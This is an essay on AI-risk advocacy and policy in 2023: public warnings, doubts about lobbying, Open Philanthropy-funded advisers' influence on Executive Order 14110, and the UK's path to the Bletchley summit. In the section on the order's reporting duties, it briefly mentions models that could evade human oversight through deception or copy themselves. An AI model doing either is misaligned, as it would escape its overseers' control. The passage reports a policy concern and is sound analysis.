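### Three public warnings in 2023

The warnings that reached the largest audiences came within about two months of each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from March 2023, asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to write shared safety rules with independent experts. If the companies did not agree quickly, it said, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

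The letter warned of danger and made a request, and appealing to governments only made sense if they might listen. Governments weren't ignoring AI at the time. GBH (2023), in *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out of control artificial intelligence race*, reported that European lawmakers were already negotiating sweeping rules. The British government had published plans that same day, promising to avoid "heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation". This was a response of a kind, though far short of a moratorium.

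Yudkowsky (2023) did not sign the letter, and objected in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a TIME magazine article of 29 March, that it was "asking for too little to solve it". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his plan, governments would track every sale of the chips used to train AI and would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His main warning was conditional, that everyone would die if people went ahead. But he also wrote that if governments adopted his policy, he and his partner would tell each other that a miracle had happened, which implies a forecast that governments would fall short.

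In the same article, he becomes less sure of it. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the risk, they tended to say that perhaps nobody should build the technology. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", and he said that people who reacted so sanely deserved to hear how bad the situation was. According to MIRI, the article was TIME's most visited page for a week. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* noted that the article had come up at a White House press briefing, and compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a satirical film in which politicians shrug off an approaching comet. If the comparison was fair, the article had reached the White House but had not yet persuaded anybody there.

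The last of the three was a single sentence, announced on 30 May in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence contains no forecast of what governments will do. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, was if anything encouraging, saying that it was "not too early" to set up safeguards and that the world had already cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

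The organisers mainly wanted to make the subject easier to talk about. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion". In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they said they hoped to bring the risk further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can express without seeming absurd. Yudkowsky had described a fire alarm as doing much the same thing. Hendrycks and his colleagues tried to do it by collecting signatures, and politicians including the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, took notice.

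Of the three, only the TIME article forecast neglect, and it did so indirectly. Schubert had suggested that an unconditional prediction of disaster might be more likely to persuade a minister to act than a conditional one, but the broadest appeal made no prediction. This may have helped its organisers recruit signatories, since a company head can more easily sign a sentence about priorities than one saying that governments will fail.

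The organisers may well have expected neglect privately, since few people organise an open letter to ask for something they think is about to happen anyway. But they presumably expected governments to neglect AI unless somebody spoke up, and a government that acts after that hasn't proved them wrong.

### How pessimism kept people out of politics

Three months before the pause letter, some of the people most afraid of AI still thought slowing it down was hopeless. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that they had "dismissed and ignored" the idea. She caricatured them as spending fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, giving up because it was too hard, and still thinking it delusional to ask others to stop building dangerous ones. She called this a "can't do attitude" and wrote that if they had treated technical research the same way, Yudkowsky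 would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and quit.

Forecasts of neglect were among the excuses she had collected. She quoted Steven Byrnes, who thought attempts to slow research through regulation "would fail", because politicians, voters and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. Other people had told her that regulators knew too little about advanced AI to regulate it well, or that it was practically impossible to convince even AI professors of the danger.

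Grace answered all of these objections. Societies had held back plenty of valuable technologies, including nuclear power and human cloning. American regulators had banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. She also thought that ignorant regulators slow things down every day, usually without meaning to. As for persuasion, the median machine-learning researcher in one survey already put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%, and a make-up artist at Sephora had ranted to her at length about the dangers of advanced AI.

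Grace's essay doesn't show that forecasts of neglect were the main reason people held back. Byrnes also feared that AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as enemies. Others worried about losing a race with China, disliked conflict, or hoped that advanced AI would arrive in time to lengthen their lives. Grace was also describing her own part of a large community, and she acknowledged that things might be different in Washington.

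MIRI's account of itself is better evidence, because it describes what an organisation did with its money and staff. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published that January, MIRI (2024) said that the difficulties of an international agreement to halt AI had seemed obvious, so until recently it had placed "much more hope" in a technical solution. It had aimed its outreach mostly at people who might do technical work. After Soares announced in December 2020 that MIRI's latest research programme had largely failed, MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, writing up its views and debating with other people who worked on the risk, rather than turning to governments.

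MIRI turned to policy in 2023, after finding the public and policymakers "more receptive" to arguments about extinction than it had expected. Its new chief executive attended a Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on an AI catastrophe. MIRI said that at the start of the year it would not have predicted this level of interest. The interest prompted MIRI's policy programme, so the programme can't have caused it, although the TIME article and a podcast interview Yudkowsky gave in February may have added to it.

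Low hopes of governments were only part of the explanation, however. MIRI had also lost hope in technical research, and it chose policy work, which it still thought would very probably fail, because every other plan it knew of looked worse. Someone who is pessimistic about governments may therefore still lobby them if the alternatives look even less promising. The forecast of neglect discouraged MIRI from lobbying while research seemed more likely to succeed.

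The direct loss of lobbying from MIRI's pessimism was probably small. MIRI (2024) reported spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. Half of that would have paid for a modest number of lobbyists in a few capitals. MIRI's pessimism may have mattered more by influencing what other people thought was worth trying.

An exchange from November 2023, in the comments under a dialogue about AI policy, offers some evidence of that influence. A commenter who worked at OpenAI wrote that "doomers" had been "far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT", and that he and others had said so beforehand. Somebody who had spent several years recruiting for a secret research programme replied that they had indeed been pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021. Their main objection was that they knew of no policies that would help. They also disliked seeing effective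 altruists seek positions of power without a clear idea of how to use them.

This former sceptic had since decided to put less trust in Yudkowsky's "rhetoric about how the world works" when he didn't back it up with a clear model. That suggests his pessimism had spread to them and helped to keep them away from policy. In a separate discussion, another commenter recalled that in early 2023 Yudkowsky still thought anyone attempting AI policy was hopelessly naive and should first try to ban gain-of-function research, to find out how hard policy is. The former sceptic still thought it was unclear how much pessimism was right, because governments might yet intervene in useless or catastrophically harmful ways.

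The commenter who described Yudkowsky's views was replying to a post whose author complained that the pessimists were unprepared when the public turned out to be fairly open to regulation. Someone objected that before ChatGPT hardly anyone thought general AI would come so soon, so politicians could not have been expected to care. This seems a good reason not to have lobbied, but it does little to excuse having no proposals ready, because policies can be drafted before politicians want them.

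The forecast that governments would neglect AI risk probably helped a little to cause that neglect. It can't have fulfilled itself completely, since governments acted in 2023. There is no good way to tell whether more lobbying in 2018 would have made them act sooner.

### Who did the lobbying?

Like the pessimists, the hopeful people in government were often quiet about AI risk. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, the dialogue above those comments, Oliver Habryka and OliviaJ discussed how openly people in AI policy should talk about extinction. Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, said that for about five years people working on AI governance had usually been the "loudest voices" for saying less about it in public. They were afraid of looking like clowns and of spoiling their chances with officials.

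In Habryka's telling, this lasted until the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder had been a leading donor to effective altruism, and many people stopped deferring to the movement's cautious consensus. Some of them spoke out through the pause letter, the TIME article and the extinction statement, and Habryka thought this was what had moved policy. He guessed they could have spoken out at least a year earlier, and perhaps in 2015, when Bill Gates and Elon Musk were already talking about the risk.

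He also offered a competing explanation, that everything depended on ChatGPT and GPT-4 and that anyone who had spoken up sooner would have been ridiculed. OliviaJ, who had moved to Washington, leaned towards this explanation. She had heard second-hand of a person whose congressional office took them less seriously after they mentioned existential risk. She doubted that people could have spoken loudly about extinction before ChatGPT without the backlash they feared. But she thought that the governance staff would not have been the first to speak out even in 2023, and she was glad that the Center for AI Safety had done so.

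These are the recollections of two people, and Habryka had long disliked the governance staff's secrecy, but neither described the staff as fatalists. People who guard their reputation with officials presumably think those officials might do something useful. The staff neglected public campaigning to protect influence they valued, while MIRI neglected it because it thought influence over governments was hardly worth seeking.

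This split is understandable because the case for lobbying depends on how much difference lobbying makes, which is separate from how likely governments are to neglect the problem. The invented numbers below illustrate this for three people.

| What the person believes | Chance of a serious response without lobbying | Chance with lobbying | Gain from lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments will neglect AI risk whatever anyone does | 10% | 10% | None |
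| Governments will neglect AI risk unless somebody presses them | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Governments will respond without any pressure | 80% | 80% | None |

A fatalist has no reason to lobby governments because he thinks it is futile, and an optimist has none because he thinks it is unnecessary. The people with a reason to lobby are those who think governments will act only if pressed. But people are rarely so absolute, and someone who fears extinction may think that even a one-point gain in the chance of avoiding it is worth years of work. MIRI eventually came to roughly this view.

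Active campaigners do tend to hold the belief in the table's middle row. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who runs a think tank, argues that catastrophe may be only a few years away and that policymakers are "still worried about the wrong risks". Its author thinks this neglect is curable, and that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 has opened a brief window of attention in which to wake policymakers up.

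This makes it hard to say that the prophecy defeated itself, because the belief that leads people to lobby is not the one that their success would disprove. An advocate who believes that governments will neglect AI unless somebody presses them is making a conditional forecast, like the safe version of Jonah's. If he presses them and they respond, his forecast is still right. Their response would refute a fatalist, who said that governments would neglect AI regardless, but fatalism gives nobody a reason to lobby.

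The prophecy could still have been self-defeating if someone heard the fatalists and set out to prove them wrong. The closest example is Grace, who wrote her essay because people around her kept saying that slowing AI was hopeless. She had the impression that those she argued with were moving towards her view. The reader of Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay who resolved to stop waiting is another possible case. But neither example leads to a government decision, and both have to be weighed against the people the same pessimism discouraged.

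The pessimists have a better claim to credit for warning of the danger than for predicting neglect. Grace named Yudkowsky among the early thinkers who had persuaded her to worry about AI, but she rejected the fatalism that often came with the worry. If enough others did the same, the pessimists helped bring about a response they had not expected, much as the chemists' warning about CFCs led to a treaty that worked better than Stolarski had thought possible. Their low opinion of governments would then have been an ordinary misjudgement that slightly delayed their own side.

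## Did advisers placed in Washington shape the 2023 executive order?

While MIRI was putting most of its hope in technical research, Open Philanthropy was paying for people who could advise the American government about AI. Some of them later contributed to Executive Order 14110. If the order resulted from their advice, donors who gave because AI risk looked neglected helped end that neglect. But an adviser can also supply a clause for an order that the president would have signed anyway, so showing that advisers influenced the decision requires separate evidence from showing that they influenced the wording.

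### Grants and fellows

About two weeks before Biden signed the order, Politico (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, described how Open Philanthropy had paid for expertise on AI across the capital. The foundation's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grants that bear most on the order went to three organisations:

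| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before its 2019 launch | CSET | $55 million | Starting the centre |
| 2021 | CSET | $42 million | Further support |
| 2022 | Horizon fellowship | Nearly $3 million | The first group of fellows |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Research on biosecurity |

These add up to about $115 million over roughly five years, which is a lot for a think tank but not by Washington standards. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, noted that five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022 alone.

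The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a research centre at Georgetown University. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, left to work on technology and national security in the Biden White House, then became head of RAND, a large policy research organisation that does much of its work for the federal government. According to Politico, he could spend both of RAND's 2023 grants at his own discretion.

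Matheny's discretion over the two grants probably mattered more than their size. RAND takes in over $350 million a year, so the grants came to less than 5% of one year's revenue. But RAND's clients usually pay for an answer to a particular question. In *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, Matheny told the interviewer Jordan Schneider that the sponsor owns the question and RAND owns the results. He added that, thanks partly to foundations, RAND had at least as much unconstrained money as in its early years. With such money, his researchers could study catastrophic AI risk before any agency asked them to.

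The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits people with technical knowledge and pays for them to work temporarily in government offices and think tanks. By October 2023, Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the Senate's work on AI under Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked for two congressional committees, for the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at RAND and CSET.

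The best-known placements were in Congress, which didn't write the executive order. Some of those fellows also did little work on AI rules. Young's office said that its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and a Senate Commerce Committee aide said that the committee's fellow had worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and science funding. Fellows in the departments may have commented on drafts of the order, since it gave those departments long lists of tasks, but Politico reported no instance of this. Horizon's placements therefore only weakly support the claim that the network shaped the order, though they are good evidence that it had reached Congress.

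The programme kept growing. A later Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and others at the Defense and Commerce departments and the White House. Good Ventures, another foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna run, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Many fellows received job offers from the offices that had hosted them, so a temporary placement could turn into a career in government.

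### Borrowed officials

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets the federal government borrow specialists from universities and think tanks for hard-to-fill jobs. Their home organisation usually keeps paying them. According to Politico, the Act also allows nonprofits such as Horizon to cover the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies.

The Washington Examiner used official records to describe one such loan in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny, who worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, used the Act to bring in Ben Buchanan, the director of CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university every month.

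Taxpayers covered Buchanan's pay, so the arrangement is less alarming than if a donor had paid a White House official directly. But he came from a centre that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, and the centre's founder had requested him. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to Biden and his senior staff. He also pointed out that President Trump had used the same Act to hire AI experts. The newspaper cautioned that donors often choose people who already agree with them, so a shared opinion doesn't show that the donor dictated it.

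The records concern Buchanan's hiring, and the policy that the newspaper linked to him was the restriction on selling advanced chips to China. But he was still at the White House when Biden signed the order. Popular Science's *Here's what to know about President Biden's sweeping AI executive order* identified him as the White House adviser for AI, so someone from the network held a senior AI post at the time. The public record doesn't show which parts of the order he wrote, if any.

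Other donors had done similar things. In *Playing Both Sides*, Winters (2022) described how the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had indirectly paid people who worked in the White House science office, including one who later became its chief of staff.

### Was it a conflict of interest?

Critics of the network made two complaints, one of them about money. Moskovitz had invested in the AI company Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board, and in September 2023 Matheny joined the trust that helps oversee it. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has an interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel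 lobby group paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that looked independent.

The other complaint, made by Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, was that a focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked in the Biden administration, called the fear of catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He worried that Congress would make only one serious attempt at AI policy and aim it at the wrong problem.

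Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, answered that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation took no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even early on, when Horizon's founders were consultants to the foundation. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

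An earlier document, from August 2022, makes the answer about screening less convincing. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Some fellows have since published essays against the apocalyptic view. Even without screening, though, Horizon could end up with a lopsided group, because people who fear an AI catastrophe have an obvious reason to apply for a fellowship in AI policy, while others with the same skills can earn far more in industry.

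The financial complaint is harder to sustain against the order itself. Raji argued that a licensing system would protect companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because only large firms could afford to comply. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden those firms and spare small ones. Raji may well be right about licensing, but Biden's order created no licences. Its reporting duties fell mainly on companies training general-purpose models larger than any that existed and on owners of very large computing clusters, so most small competitors had nothing to report. The order's lower threshold for models trained on biological data could have reached some smaller developers.

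Both sides agreed that the fellows were welcome because Washington had very few staff who understood AI. Zwetsloot said that government offices should have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists couldn't overpower them, and that he hoped fellowships like his would become unnecessary. The shortage gave outside advisers a chance to influence officials who already wanted to act but didn't know what to write.

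### RAND and the reporting duties

RAND had a more direct connection to the order than Horizon did. At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny said RAND's analyses had "informed" a major executive action he expected from the White House the following week. The Washington Examiner later quoted the remark.

How much RAND contributed is disputed. In September 2024 Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny to demand an explanation. He cited a December 2023 Politico report that RAND's senior information scientist and several colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. According to the letter, a RAND spokesperson had described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some of the provisions. Either way, RAND gave proposals to the people writing the order, but it is unclear from either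 description how much of its wording was kept.

Jeff Alstott, the information scientist, had worked at the White House science office and the National Security Council before joining RAND, so he knew the institutions he was advising. In April 2023, the month of RAND's first AI grant, he emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had already shown the plan to about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the plan wasn't finished.

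Section 4 is the part of the order on safety and security, and its reporting duties are in section 4.2. The text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), gives the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that are developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security or public health, for instance by helping amateurs to make biological weapons. The companies had to tell the government about:

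- their training plans;
- who held the finished model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does;
- how they protected the model from theft;
- the results of their red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour.

Until the department chose a better definition, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

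Some of the order's wording reflects a fear of losing control of AI. Its definition of a dual-use model includes models that could evade human oversight through deception, and it required companies to report any tests of whether a model could copy itself. These concerns were common among the people Open Philanthropy funded and much rarer among the groups that lobbied the White House about discrimination or jobs. The wording suggests that somebody who shared the network's concerns influenced the text, but it doesn't show who.

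### Alstott's six recommendations

Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" that a senior RAND official had given to Congress. The official was Alstott, who testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, was on the same panel, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). At least two of the witnesses therefore worked for organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. Senator Mitt Romney said that the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

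Cruz opposed the order, and parts of his letter are wrong. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy the AI companies' charitable arm, wrote that the order would let officials monitor every company that was even considering an AI model, and presented the whole order as a plan to control speech. But his claim about the six recommendations can be tested, because both texts are public. The left-hand column below summarises what *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) recommended.

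| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operators of computing clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips must report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large training runs | Operators had to report large clusters. The Commerce Department had to propose reports and identity checks for foreign customers only. No duty to secure clusters | In part |
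| 2. Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations must protect them from theft and leaks | Developers above 10²⁶ had to tell the government what protection they used. No minimum standard | As reporting only |
| 3. Independent assessors must examine these models before and during training and before release, with unsafe models held back | Developers had to report the results of their own tests. No independent assessment and no power to delay a release | Barely |
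| 4. A safe harbour where companies and government can share safety problems | Nothing general. The nearest provision set up a programme to track clinical errors involving AI in health care | No |
| 5. Companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, must check who their customers are | Officials had to write a screening framework that included customer checks. Agencies had to make buying from suppliers that followed it a condition of life-science funding | In part |
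| 6. Suppliers must screen all synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework covered dangerous sequences, with the same funding condition. The order set no length | In part |

Cruz was wrong, because the order adopted none of Alstott's six recommendations in full and left out the fourth almost entirely. Alstott had compared his third recommendation to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. The FAA can stop a launch, but under the order a company could have reported terrible test results to the government and released the model immediately. It would have been more accurate for Cruz to say that the order dealt with five of Alstott's six subjects, usually in a weaker form.

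Similar provisions in the two documents can differ in detail. Alstott suggested a threshold of 10,000 chips for clusters, whereas the order set one of 10²⁰ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performed roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly used for training. At that speed, a cluster would have needed about 100,000 H100s before its owner had to report it, ten times Alstott's figure.

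The order may have left out licensing partly for legal reasons. Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president make demands of industry for national defence. The Act is a plausible basis for demanding information, but a much weaker one for a new licensing system, which would probably have needed an act of Congress. Alstott was speaking to senators, who could pass such a law. The lack of licensing therefore doesn't prove that the White House ignored RAND.

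The best evidence of a connection is the 10²⁶ threshold. Alstott proposed it as a level several times above any existing system, and the same number appears in the order. Section 4.2 uses it as he intended, to separate the few most powerful models from all the others. The match is not conclusive, because nobody has shown which document had the number first. RAND's staff may already have been advising on the order when Alstott testified, and he could have taken the figure from a draft. It is also a round number that several people might have picked independently. But together with Matheny's remark and RAND's admission that it made recommendations, the match is fairly strong evidence that RAND influenced section 4.

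### The rest of the order

Section 4 takes up only about a quarter of the order. Much of the rest continued work that the administration had begun before ChatGPT, including the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House document that Venkatasubramanian had co-written. In the order, Biden named the Blueprint as something to build on and told his budget office to draw on it when setting minimum rules for federal agencies whose use of AI affected people's rights or safety. These agencies would have to check their systems for discrimination, tell people when they were using AI, and let them appeal to a human.

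Other provisions had equally little to do with catastrophe. The Labor Department had to remind employers who tracked staff with AI that they must still pay for every hour worked. The housing department had to explain how software for screening tenants could break fair housing law, and the attorney general had to report on the use of AI in sentencing, parole and predictive policing. Other sections covered patients, students, privacy, and visas for AI experts.

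These provisions had their own advocates. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported "significant pressure" on the White House from Democratic allies, including labour and civil rights groups. The American Civil Liberties Union was among those that met officials. A Politico passage reproduced in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023) described the order's vast scope as an apparent attempt to "paper over" a dispute between rival AI factions in Washington.

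Venkatasubramanian had feared that the network would push his concerns off the agenda, but that didn't happen, at least in the executive order. The order's two mentions of the Blueprint by name are at least as good evidence of the Blueprint's influence as the shared threshold is of RAND's. The critics' one reason to complain was that the safety and security tasks had the earliest deadlines.

### Where the decision came from

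Biden's aides said he himself had wanted to act quickly on AI. His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled him saying, "We can't move at a normal government pace." According to Boak and O'Brien, Biden thought the government had been late to deal with social media and that young people were suffering for it. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and his dog and hearing how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. A meeting to review the final order was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70.

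Reed also said that Biden had spent time at Camp David watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and had found "plenty more to worry about". Yudkowsky had once suggested that a Hollywood film might set off a panic about AI, but this film can't have started the work on the order, because Biden's staff had already been busy with AI for months when it came out in July 2023.

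In an early step that March, Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, took a laptop into the Oval Office to show him what AI could do. Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, attributed the whole push for regulation to the shock of ChatGPT. Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, cited aides who said Barack Obama had also helped draft the policy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months to shape the White House's AI approach*, Obama had discussed AI with Biden in 2022, and Biden asked for his help with an order in June 2023. Obama then joined conversations with Zients and Reed.

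Most of this comes from people who were promoting a new policy, wanted the president to look engaged, and had little reason to share the credit with a think tank. But the worries they described, about faked voices and scams against older people, fit the order. According to Boak and O'Brien, these worries led Biden to give priority to labelling AI-generated content, which had its own part of section 4. Alstott's six recommendations don't mention labelling.

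The dates also suggest that RAND wasn't the source of the decision, because Prabhakar gave her demonstration before RAND received either of its 2023 grants. They don't rule out influence from the wider network. Matheny had left the White House by the time ChatGPT appeared, but he and Buchanan had both worked on technology policy there and could plausibly have made their colleagues more inclined to take it seriously. However, no published account credits them with persuading Biden to issue an order, and several describe other reasons he had for wanting one.

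Without RAND and CSET, Biden would therefore probably still have signed an order on AI in 2023 or soon afterwards, with much the same provisions on civil rights, jobs and labelling. Section 4.2 is the part most likely to have been different. The White House might have asked for test results anyway, since AI companies had already volunteered security testing in July, but it might not have set a computing threshold or asked about models that copy themselves.

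The advisers did not gain this influence by forecasting neglect. Alstott gave the senators a conditional warning about what AI might do "unless society puts in effective guardrails", and then listed the guardrails. Matheny said the right attitude for researchers was "optimistic urgency".

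## What moved the British government in 2023?

In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper that proposed no new law on AI. Existing regulators would apply a set of principles, such as transparency and fairness, using powers they already had. Ministers expected to later require regulators to take the principles into account, but said they would drop the idea if it proved unnecessary. They cited a review by the scientist Patrick Vallance, who had warned that regulating too early could stifle innovation.

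In the white paper, the government also promised a central team to watch for risks that no single regulator covered. Its examples included "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", which officials classed as unlikely but very serious. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, published a response that welcomed the mention and offered advice. Officials had therefore already listed the danger before that spring's public warnings could have had much effect, but they planned only to monitor it.

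### How a growth fund became a safety taskforce

The taskforce on foundation models also began with a rather different purpose from the one it later took on. Ministers first announced it in March 2023, and in April they gave it £100 million. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, it would spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities. The announcement was mostly about growth, better jobs and faster diagnoses. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, did call safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop, but her reason was that people would then trust AI enough to adopt it.

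By 12 June, about seven weeks later, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had found a new purpose for the same £100 million, describing it as more than any other government was spending on AI safety. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said the "very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". Six days later, the UK government named the taskforce's chair in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* and made safety research a key focus for the coming months.

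### The meeting on 24 May

In the middle of those seven weeks, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), says they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Sunak still defended the white paper, but also said Britain was well placed to lead international discussion of AI's guardrails.

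TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak surprised his three visitors by turning from polite talk about the economy to the risks of AI. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that he wanted to know why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a safety summit planned for November, and each agreed to let the taskforce test new models before release.

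The declaration in this account sounds like the extinction statement, but the Center for AI Safety published that on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The date of the meeting is secure, because the government published its statement the same day and LBC's *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears* (2023) is time-stamped 21:54 that evening. TIME's chronology is also consistent with this date, since it places the June speech about three weeks later.

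Sunak may have seen the statement before it was published. Its organisers must have collected signatures beforehand, so one of the executives or an adviser could have shown him the text. Or TIME's sources may have confused the conversation with a later one, since they were recalling it more than a year afterwards. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

The order of events affects how much credit the statement deserves. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, wrote that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) likewise placed his June announcement of the summit in the context of the panic that followed the statement. But if Sunak was already inviting people to the summit on 24 May, the statement's publication can't have given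 him the idea. Publication could have made the summit easier to announce, or the statement could have influenced him before it was published, if he really had seen it in advance.

### From June to Bletchley

Sunak was still cautious in public that June. The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* reported that when asked whether he believed in an existential risk, he talked about jobs and misuse. By October he was pressing other countries to agree that AI could cause "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*). Later that month he repeated the extinction statement almost word for word, as City AM's *Rishi Sunak* reported. This is the clearest sign that any of the public warnings affected British policy.

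Many of the signatories would have liked Sunak to draw a different conclusion. Quartz's *UK PM Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI* quoted him saying that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand.

A week after the Bletchley summit, Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for it, listed its results for MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Besides the declaration, governments had agreed to produce a report on the state of the science, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and to hold two more summits. Nine companies had agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford admitted that none of this was binding, and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

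The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, told the committee that it had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government had promised to keep funding it at that level until the end of the decade.

### Who advised Sunak?

Warnings reached Downing Street months before the public letters. According to *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), the adviser Henry de Zoete arrived there in 2022 and told the head of the civil service that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had told the White House they did not fully understand what their models were doing or how risky they might be. De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing fake of his own voice. Geoffrey Hinton warned a Cabinet Office minister that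 a superintelligent system might persuade people to do almost anything, and Hassabis briefed Sunak on whether AI threatened human existence.

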